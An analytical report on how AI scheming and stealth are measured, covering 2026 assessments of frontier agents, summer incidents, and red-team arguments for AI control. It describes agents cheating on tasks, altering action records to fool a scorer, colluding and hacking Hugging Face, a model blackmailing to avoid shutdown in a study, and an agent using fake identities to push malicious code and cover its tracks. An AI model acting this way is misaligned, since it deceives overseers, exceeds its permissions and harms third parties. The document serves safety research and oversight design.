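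The scoring rules may explain much of this. Suppose the evaluator would certainly approve a system that confessed. If $p$ is the chance that deception works, a system that only wants points should deceive whenever

$$15p - 10(1-p) > 5$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 60%. The instructions also told the models that they were misaligned and capable of sophisticated manipulation. Their choice to deceive therefore reveals little about what they would do without that role.

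The success rates also need to be compared with the rates that honest behavior would achieve. If Alex accepts 95% of Maya's recommendations whatever she says, she can reach a 95% success rate without any skill at deception. In Peer Evaluation, the useful comparison would be how often the evaluator approves a system that really is aligned.

Success against an AI victim may not carry over to people either. Shanghai AI Lab had models try to change the opinions of human volunteers and of another AI model, o4-mini, on the same topics. Persuasion need not involve deception, but the choice of audience made a large difference:

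| Persuader | Success with people | Success with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 90% |
| o4-mini | 54% | 55% |

GPT-4o was less successful than o4-mini with people but much more successful with the AI audience. A test that uses an AI as the victim could therefore rank models in the wrong order for a company that uses a human overseer.

### Do the tests measure obedience?

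Critics argue that many scheming tests show only that a model does what its prompt suggests. In Transformer's news article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Oxford researcher Harry Mayne says that scheming requires intent, so the model must act of its own accord. In the same article, José Orallo of Cambridge objects to researchers trying a prompt, getting a bad result and treating it as a discovery. He wants them to ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it. Summerfield and colleagues similarly complain that control conditions are missing.

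One target of the criticism is an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer that the researchers had closed off milder options until the harmful one looked best. He answered the criticism by saying that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone and that it could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the study, said Anthropic had made it very clear that this was a stress test. Other researchers say the criticism applies to only some of the work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt his work was being lumped in with the rest. Transformer notes that Summerfield and colleagues had credited a study Greenblatt led with having a strong control condition.

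The critics are largely right about propensity. If researchers remove every harmless way to reach a goal, the result can show that harmful behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use. Better controls can partly address this problem. In *Trilemma*, agents made false claims at broadly similar rates (32% and 41%) whether a user told her agent which outcome she wanted or left it to work this out. The agents did not need to be told the goal explicitly to lie, although they were still serving the user's wishes. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now also state their hypotheses about a model's abilities and tendencies before designing experiments.

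Obedience is much less of a problem for a test of capability. If the payroll agent is told to deceive the engineer and succeeds, it has the skill needed for that trial, whatever its motive. But if the prompt supplies the strategy, the test measures only how well the agent carries it out. Success under instruction is also stronger evidence of capability than failure is of its absence, because an agent that fails may not have followed the instruction.

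## What 2026 assessments found about current models

Outside researchers usually test a model around the time its developer releases it. By then the developer's staff may have used it for some time to write code and run experiments, often giving it much the same access to company systems as they have. In February and March 2026, METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, is one of the few assessments of both task competence and strategic capability in the same models.

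### What METR asked and what it could see

METR assessed whether these agents could have started a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). Motive corresponds to propensity. METR counts an agent's skill at stealth under means and the quality of the monitoring under opportunity.

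Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of that information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

METR acknowledges that this arrangement has drawbacks. A company could drop out without public disclosure at any time before it approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. It still stands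 by its conclusions, but the report doesn't show which company's agents were best at stealth or which company had the weakest monitoring.

### Weeks of engineering, but poor strategic judgement

In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR assessed agents using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents did best where progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

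The models did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. To test their judgement, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring. METR reports, in a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), that Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance. The models only had to recognise a good plan, without building or hiding anything, so weak programming can't explain the score.

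The set of strategies is small, though. If a model gives one verdict per strategy, guessing gets 16 right on average, and between 11 and 21 right about 95% of the time. A model that could judge 60% of strategies correctly would still get 18 or fewer right in about 40% of such tests, while one that could judge 80% correctly would almost never score that low. The result is therefore good evidence that the models lack strong judgement, but they may still judge slightly better than chance. They may also have lacked facts about how Anthropic's monitoring works, and refusals or sandbagging could have lowered their scores.

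METR saw similar problems when agents attempted covert work. Some gave incoherent justifications, and some attracted a monitor's attention while checking whether their sabotage had worked. METR found that in areas like this, agents often made "critical judgment errors that competent humans would have been unlikely to make". This comparison describes what METR observed, so it is harder for an outsider to check than a score.

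Agents also showed poor judgement when they had no overseer to deceive. 80,000 Hours describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. If agents are bad at stealth mostly because they have poor judgement in open-ended work, developers may well make them stealthier without meaning to, because customers want agents with better judgement.

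### METR's explanation

METR attributes the difference to what it calls hill-climbing, or improving through many small attempts with quick feedback on each. Agents seemed much weaker where hill-climbing was difficult or risky, and it is both in covert work.

This explanation fits the results, but checkable software projects and covert ones differ in other ways too. Models can learn programming from a vast amount of public text, but very little of that text describes how a particular company monitors its agents. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so some of their apparent weakness at stealth may come from this training rather than a lack of ability. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the number of attempts a model can make without penalty.

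The explanation matters for predicting how quickly agents will improve at stealth. If they lack feedback, they should improve once they can practise where failure has no consequences. If they lack facts, they could improve much faster, perhaps as soon as one of them reads the company's internal documentation.

### Small rogue deployments, but not robust ones

METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. An agent might also start a rogue deployment to help it finish a task, for example by getting more computing power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

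METR's evidence shows that such conduct happens but is a poor guide to how often. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, staff judged more than 100 solutions from their own tests to be cheating and included only the cases that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 incidents came from public sources, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. That high share probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses rather than how badly its models behave.

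The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning had a good chance of catching misconduct. The companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could be fooled.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

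Much of this difference comes from the overseer. A small deployment has to go unnoticed by staff who have no reason to look for it. In an investigation, the same staff have time, authority and a suspicion, and they can compare an agent's account with records from several independent systems. The researcher at Anthropic estimated that a misaligned model trying to achieve anything meaningful there would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

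### How cheating distorted a test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

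| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

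Strategic capability can therefore inflate a measure of task competence. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it can count only the cheating it detects. A model that cheated just as often but hid it better would get a longer time horizon.

METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI was catching and reporting cheating and clumsy concealment, OpenAI would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

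A long list of catches doesn't show how much the company missed. METR's reassurance also rested partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments, but within weeks OpenAI failed to notice hundreds of its agents attacking another company from a test environment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to break into programs using a specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

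OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kokotajlo told the Senate that there were a thousand attackers, which was a little high. By early morning on 12 July, they had got deep into the company's infrastructure and reached private records. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

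This took a great deal of technical skill, some of which came from working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents volunteered, or gave in to pressure, to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would inform the others. Penalizing failure protects overseers less when agents make such sacrifices. A failed experiment may end one agent's run, but the hundreds that remain can learn from it, so the group can still use trial and error, which a test of one agent working alone would not reveal.

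The agents were far better at hacking than at working out how they were being checked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without breaking into the program. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify answers obtained this way. Most of their collective effort went into fooling that scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read their records. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the answers.

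The agents made little effort to deceive people. At least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset showed interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. When they stated a purpose for this in their reasoning, it was always to fool the scorer. They showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although anyone with the full record could have read it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that many agents recognised that attacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did so.

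Even so, OpenAI took about a week to notice. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. An internal OpenAI alert on 19 July led staff to evidence that their own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

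Weak oversight is a better explanation than stealth for why the attack went undiscovered for a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Agents had used unapproved message boards during training since May. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and wiped the system the agents had been using to communicate. It then restarted its experiments, and within about a day agents were messaging each other again. The attack therefore caused serious harm mainly through technical skill, broad access and a slow response.

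The finding that the agents barely tried to fool people is less certain than the rest. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught any. All the altered records they found were obvious tests, and they can't rule out having missed subtler alterations.

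### The other incidents of the summer

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its past evaluations, and it found three occasions on which its models had started hacking real organisations. An outside evaluation company, Irregular, had accidentally given the models internet access. OpenAI then disclosed that the same mistake by Irregular had allowed some of its models to hack a real target, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. Moody reports another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to help each other with tasks and made some of their edits under an administrator's name.

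The clearest attempt to deceive a person came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

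AISI identified 19 actions outside the intended scope of the tests, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. It learned of the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

This case comes closer to strategic capability than the attack on Hugging Face. The agent picked out a particular human reviewer, worked out what might sway that person, and tried to cover its tracks. It failed against one maintainer doing an ordinary review, like the one the engineer gives the payroll agent's changes. A single failure can't establish a success rate, and the agent might have done better with a busier or more trusting reviewer. The attempt does show that an agent can start deceiving people without being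 told to. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI said it had never before seen unprompted deception of this severity against a real person.

Experts disagree about how much to read into these incidents. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that the AI systems had done the hacking people asked them to do. In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Hobbhahn told him that the pattern should be taken extremely seriously, because similar behaviour has appeared at several developers with enormous financial reasons to prevent it.

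Mitchell's point is strong for the hacking itself, since the agents were told to hack. AISI had deliberately switched off safety filters and allowed internet access, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, notes that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had materially different causes and that none happened in ordinary commercial use. The assignment explains the fake identities and altered records less well. In some of AISI's runs, agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

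### What changed later in 2026

METR's more recent publications mostly concern task competence, especially the skills that speed up AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

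There is less new evidence about stealth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's own report, so it contains no new test of what the models could hide. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second assessment exercise, which ran from August to October. On 5 December, METR's home page featured one result of its autumn work, an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, but no second *Frontier Risk Report*.

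Based on AISI's tests of new models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Several of METR's findings therefore describe only early 2026, including the near-chance score at judging strategies, the good prospects for monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the agents' inability to hide a large deployment from an investigation. The summer's incidents are more recent, but they happened when hardly anyone was watching, so they are a poor guide to how agents would fare against a company that was looking for them. In May, METR predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

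## How a red team stands in for a capable schemer

Suppose the engineer has reviewed 200 changes from the payroll agent over six months, and none has caused harm. The company has still learned very little about how well her reviews would work against a skilled and determined opponent. The agent may never have tried to get anything past her, or it may have tried clumsily, which would fit how poorly agents of its kind did at stealth in early 2026.

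Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand of the agent's changes is a deliberate attempt to do harm, and that the company eventually discovers the damage from any attempt the reviewer misses. If she catches 99% of attempts, there is a 99.8% chance that the 200 changes made in six months will do no harm. If she approves everything unread, the chance is still 82%. Six harmless months are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with an excellent reviewer as with a useless one, so they are weak evidence of her skill.

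AI control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold against a model that was trying to defeat them. A red team plays the adversary because people can try their hardest when asked, which a model might not do. But the company is worried about the agent, so it also needs a reason to believe that the agent would fail where the red team failed.

### Which safety claim the evidence supports

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four types and compares them to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond.

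| Type of claim | Why the diamond is safe | What the payroll company would say |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The agent couldn't make a harmful change even if nobody reviewed its work |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The agent could make one, but the engineer's review would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The agent could get one past her, but reliably wouldn't |
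| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | A credible AI adviser says the agent is safe |

If a red team fails to get anything past the engineer, that supports the control claim. It doesn't support a claim of inability, because it doesn't show what the agent could do if the engineer weren't there. It also doesn't show anything about the agent's motives, because people made the attempts. If the red team succeeds, the company has found a weakness in its review but still doesn't know whether the agent could exploit it.

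The term "red team" can be confusing here because red teams also help support other claims. To support a claim of inability, Clymer and colleagues have the red team list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and design safe tasks that require the same abilities. The model itself then attempts those tasks, and its failure is the evidence of inability. Behavioural red-teaming instead provides evidence about trustworthiness.

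The payroll company can't claim inability, since an agent that can repair the overtime rule can also break it. Other developers will end up in the same position. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, but this would stop working once systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. Clymer and colleagues likewise expected developers to move on to control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference.

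A control argument cautiously assumes that the model is pursuing its best available strategy for causing harm. Balesni and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the model can scheme, that it will scheme, and that its scheming will lead to an unacceptable outcome. A control argument sets the first two to one and argues that the safeguards keep the third low. The company doesn't have to determine whether the agent is honest, which it has no good way to measure, but it does have to show that its safeguards would hold against an opponent it has never seen at full strength.

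### The four premises

The stand-in argument has four premises:

1. **Ability:** the red team is at least as able as the model at the relevant skill.
2. **Effort:** the red team tried hard enough.
3. **Situation:** the red team's situation resembled the model's.
4. **Result:** the red team failed.

The conclusion is that the model would probably fail too. Let $q_M$ be the chance that an attempt by the model gets past the overseer, and let $q_R$ be the same chance for the red team. The premises about ability, effort and situation support the claim that $q_M$ is no higher than $q_R$. The result supports the claim that $q_R$ is below some small number $u$. Together they give

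$$q_M \le q_R \le u$$

The red team's failed attempts support only the right-hand inequality. Even ten thousand failures would give the company no reason to believe the left-hand one, which needs separate evidence.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the people behind a safety case look for its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. Treating a red team as if it were the model is a large simplification, and it may be true enough for one agent in one job but not for another.

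### Evidence for each premise

The relevant skill in the payroll case is getting an unwanted change past this engineer. That takes some programming, so a team of persuasive people who can't write payroll code would fail for uninformative reasons, just as a weak model would. The best evidence that the team is skilled enough would be that it clearly outperforms the model on the same exercises. METR's set of 32 strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring could serve as one such exercise. But if the model deliberately underperforms, the comparison will make the red team look better than it is.

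Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the model, but they give reasons why this may be true for now. The team can learn from failed attempts, while a model that fails will probably get caught. The team can also use knowledge and tools the model lacks, such as the company's security procedures or a search engine, and get help from weaker AI systems that the developer trusts. Clymer and colleagues gave similar reasons in 2024 and asked only that the team be "sufficiently competitive". Most of these advantages come from the team's position rather than its skill, so a more skilled model could still outdo it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that the premise of a more capable red team will become hard to justify once systems rival human experts.

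The premise is easier to defend when the adversary is a person. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose safeguards have to stop novices from using an AI assistant to do large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. One claim in the safety case is that red-team members are on average more competent than these novices, as well as competitively resourced and well motivated. A developer can largely support this claim by hiring experts, because it knows roughly what a novice can do, but it can be much less sure what a new model can do.

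A customer knows even less than the developer about how well a model might scheme. The payroll company can study its engineer closely and still not find out. Barrett and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write its product code but is worried about scheming. They concluded that such customers could use a safety case for the underlying model when building their own control argument, but that developers don't currently provide one.

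To show that its red team tried hard, the company should start with the team's incentives. Balesni and colleagues point out that finding flaws can delay a release, so a red team that wants the release to go ahead has a reason not to look too hard. They suggest tying the team's pay partly to the flaws it finds, keeping that pay independent of the company's success, and including outsiders. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. But outsiders face pressures too. METR, whose researcher looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, says its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies it assesses.

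The company should also report how long the team tried. In the 2025 safety case for misuse, each red-team member produces a curve that relates hours spent evading the safeguards to harmful requests fulfilled. If the safeguards would have banned a member's account, the developer adds the time it would take to get around the ban. A curve like this is much more informative than a statement that nobody succeeded, which could describe three people working for an afternoon or for three weeks. The company could also check the team's effort by leaving a known weakness in the review and seeing whether the team finds it.

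When a medical study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the study looked for adverse effects, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and that their results can change with the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available. Without those details, an outsider can't judge how much evidence a red team's failure provides.

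The situation premise covers both the adversary and the overseer. The red team should have at least the access, tools and time that the agent will have. It should also face a review no stronger than the one the company will use, or the result will be too reassuring. The engineer can cause this problem herself, because she will probably read more carefully when she knows an exercise is under way. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers can become less vigilant during routine work and long periods without incidents. The company could allow for this by mixing the red team's changes into her ordinary work over several months, with safeguards to stop any harmful change from going live.

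Changes that break the program before the engineer sees them don't test her, so they shouldn't count as failures. The company has to decide beforehand whether it counts as a success when she misses a change but an automated check catches it an hour later. Someone other than the red team or the engineer should make these judgments, since both have a stake in them.

All of this evidence concerns one version of the model, and the developer would have to assess a more capable version's ability again. The 2025 safety case therefore estimates risk only a month ahead, and the red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release.

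### A proposal to bound evaluation awareness

A 2026 proposal applies the stand-in argument to evaluation awareness. Developers want to know how well a new model can tell tests from real use before they decide whether to deploy it, but they can't measure this directly without deploying it.

Making the tests more realistic helps only up to a point. A test of an untrusted model has to be safe, so it must limit what the model can affect. A deployed model needs some power to affect the world to be useful, and a capable model could look for that difference. A developer could simulate deployment and compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in a test, but if the simulation is safe, the model may recognise it as another test.

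Under the proposal, a red team the developer trusts would take the model's place. The team would work in two kinds of environment, one closely based on the developer's tests and the other on real use, and try to work out which was which. Because the developer trusts the team, the second environment can carry the risks of real use, such as letting members run code, submit jobs to a computing cluster and browse the internet. If they couldn't tell the environments apart, that would be some evidence that a model of roughly expert ability couldn't either. The proposal doesn't extend to strongly superhuman models, which its authors expect to recognise tests.

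They split the task into two skills. The first is exploring for evidence, for example by checking whether a tool returns realistic information. They think people can compete with expert-level models at this. The second is integrating the evidence, or working out what the clues imply together. Models may already be better than people at this, because a model trained on enormous amounts of text can sometimes infer a surprising amount about where a passage came from. The red team couldn't just ask the untrusted model for its opinion, because the model might sandbag.

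The red team would instead save transcripts of its exploration, label each one as a test or real use, and train a classifier built on the model to predict the labels. This would draw on the model's own knowledge without letting it take any actions. According to the paper, a model of expert ability is unlikely to be able to resist this training. The red team would need to check the classifier on kinds of test it hadn't seen, because it might have learned only which topics the developer's tests covered, such as stealing files but not sabotaging a monitor.

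The authors acknowledge a gap in this combination. The people finish exploring before the classifier runs, whereas a model could use what it infers early on to decide where to look next. It might notice an odd phrase in a payroll file, suspect that another AI system wrote the file, and open the one folder that would confirm this. A person who missed the phrase would have no reason to open the folder, so the classifier wouldn't get the evidence in it. The authors have no strong evidence about whether models can explore this way.

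People and models also differ in ways that would give the red team too much credit. A person can notice how long a reply takes, so if simulated users answer faster than real ones, the red team has a clue that a model might lack. The team may also know that the company retired a piece of software yesterday, after the model's training data ended. A judge could ask the team to disregard such clues, but people can't fully forget what they know, and nobody can give that instruction to a trained classifier.

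The proposal compares the human red team with three other ways to estimate evaluation awareness:

| Method | Strength of evidence | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on prompts alone, with no exploration | Weak | Completely safe | Cheap |
| Have a weaker model, already in public use, explore | Stronger | Slightly risky | Quite cheap |
| Have a human red team explore | An upper bound | Safe | Expensive |
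| Have the untrusted model explore in real use | Ground truth | Maximum risk | Quite cheap |

It makes sense to start with the classifier that reads only prompts, because it takes little effort to run and can expose obviously unrealistic tests. If it can't tell tests from real use, the developer has learned little, since a deployed model can also explore its environment. The weaker model can explore too, but it probably won't try very hard to find out whether it is being tested. The last option falls short of "ground truth" because a sandbagging model could hide its awareness there as well. Judging by the table, paying people is a good choice when a developer needs a cautious estimate and can't safely use the model itself.

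This proposal has no results yet, so nobody knows how well a red team would do or how much the gap in exploration matters. It is also unclear what "can't tell the difference" should mean. Suppose a model recognises 1% of real sessions with certainty and guesses about the rest. If half the sessions are real, it will be right 50.25% of the time, which no practical experiment would distinguish from guessing. Yet it would know that it wasn't being tested in about ten of every thousand real sessions, which might be all a patient schemer needs. The developer would therefore have to check the cases in which the red team or the classifier was most confident, as well as average accuracy.

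### What 100 failed attempts can show

Suppose the red team makes 100 attempts to get a change past the payroll engineer and she catches every one. Her true rate of misses could still be above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, deal with the same problem in small medical trials where no patient suffers a particular side effect. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound $u$ is the value of $q$ that makes this chance exactly 5%:

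$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 attempts, $u$ is about 3%. If her true miss rate were higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all 100. For more than about 30 attempts, $u$ is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
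| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless because nobody has yet come to harm. The bound also depends on how many working changes were tested. If 40 of the 100 never worked, the remaining 60 give a bound of 4.9%.

A bigger problem is that the attempts aren't independent. Patients in a trial mostly don't affect one another's side effects, but red-team members share and reuse ideas. Suppose five people each have a different idea and try 20 small variations on it, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The company then has closer to five attempts than to 100, and the upper bound is 45%. It would learn more from 100 different approaches than from 1,000 variations on a few.

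The bound also applies only to attempts like those the team made. If every attempt altered the overtime rule, which the engineer knows by heart, then 100 failures are almost no evidence that she would catch a change to the logging code, which she has never opened. They also don't show how well she would do with half the time.

A schemer would also choose its approach, whereas the bound describes an average over the approaches the team tried. Suppose one approach in 50 always works and the rest never do. A team that picked approaches at random would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time, but a model that could recognise the right approach would succeed on its first attempt. A good red team also looks for the best approach, so its judgement matters as much as the number of attempts it makes.

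The 3% is a rate per attempt, and the agent can keep trying until someone notices a failure. An attempt can fail unnoticed, for instance if another check blocks it and nobody looks into why. If someone notices half of all failed attempts, an agent with a 3% chance per attempt will eventually succeed about 6% of the time. If someone notices only 5% of them, the agent will eventually succeed about 38% of the time. The company should therefore record both how often attempts fail and how often those failures lead to suspicion.

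More attempts can't make up for doubt about the other premises. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the red team is a fair stand-in, and assumes the worst if it isn't, namely that the agent would always succeed. Taking 3% as the agent's success rate if the stand-in is fair, its overall chance per attempt is

$$0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 13\%$$

Raising the number of failed attempts from 100 to 1,000 would lower this only to about 10%. The company would do better to spend the money comparing the red team's abilities with the agent's.

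### Extra advantages and what they cost

The argument requires only that the model do no better than the red team, so the company can make the argument safer by helping the team. It could tell the team what the engineer usually checks, let it try again after she catches it, or give it a month for work that the agent would have to do in a day. If the team still fails, the agent would probably fail too, even if it were somewhat more skilled than the team. Any error from the extra help is likely to overstate the agent's chances. The time and knowledge clues in the evaluation-awareness proposal similarly raise the red team's score above what a model would get.

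The help given to the red team has to make up for the particular weakness that worries the company. For example, an agent may be able to read the whole payroll system in a few minutes. Extra time or a trusted AI system to search the code might compensate for the red team's slower reading, but knowing when the engineer takes her lunch would not.

The company could also measure how much help the team needs before it succeeds. This would be a version of what Clymer and colleagues (2024) called a margin of safety, which they proposed to measure by testing models on easier forms of a dangerous task. A review that fails only when the engineer has five minutes per change and the team knows exactly what she will read has a wide margin. If the team gets through after one small hint, the company has much less room to underestimate the agent's ability.

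Too much help makes the red team's successes hard to interpret. Suppose the team gets 2% of its changes through without the engineer's checklist and 20% through with it, and the company will accept no more than 5%. If the agent can't see the checklist, the 20% figure may lead the company to reject a useful agent or add review it doesn't need. At 40 changes a week, an extra hour of review for each would take up a second engineer's full working week. But if the checklist sits in a folder that the agent can open, 20% is the realistic figure and the extra review may be worthwhile.

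An overpowered red team also makes it hard to compare safeguards. If it knows so much that it beats one reviewer and two reviewers nearly every time, the company can't tell whether the second reviewer would help against the agent. Running the exercise with and without each advantage would avoid some of these problems and show which advantages matter, but it would take more of the red team's time.

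How cautious a red-team test should be depends on the harm a failure could cause. Clymer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that regulators set lower acceptable probabilities for more severe outcomes, as aviation authorities do. The payroll company can correct a wrong overtime payment the following month, so a realistic red team may be enough, and a very cautious test could cost more than the errors it prevents. A developer whose agent could copy out the weights of a dangerous model has much more reason to give the red team every advantage it can, and to accept that some of the extra protection will prove unnecessary.

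## Where the red-team substitution breaks down, and what can replace it

A red team can be a poor substitute for the model even when it has every advantage. Any premise of the argument for using one can be false, and even a sound argument stops holding once the model becomes a better strategist than the red team.

### Different kinds of ability

Experienced people may be better than a model at deciding when to wait or guessing how a suspicious engineer would react, but a model may infer more from small textual cues.

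Suppose the red team gets a change past the engineer 3% of the time through planning and never through textual cues, while the agent succeeds 1% of the time through planning and 10% of the time through cues. If the two routes are independent, the agent's overall chance is

$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.90) \approx 11\%$$

The people are better planners than the agent and their 3% is a valid result, but the agent is more than three times as likely to succeed. Comparing only the people's plans with the agent's would have wrongly reassured the company. The classifier in the evaluation-awareness proposal would recover only some of what the team missed.

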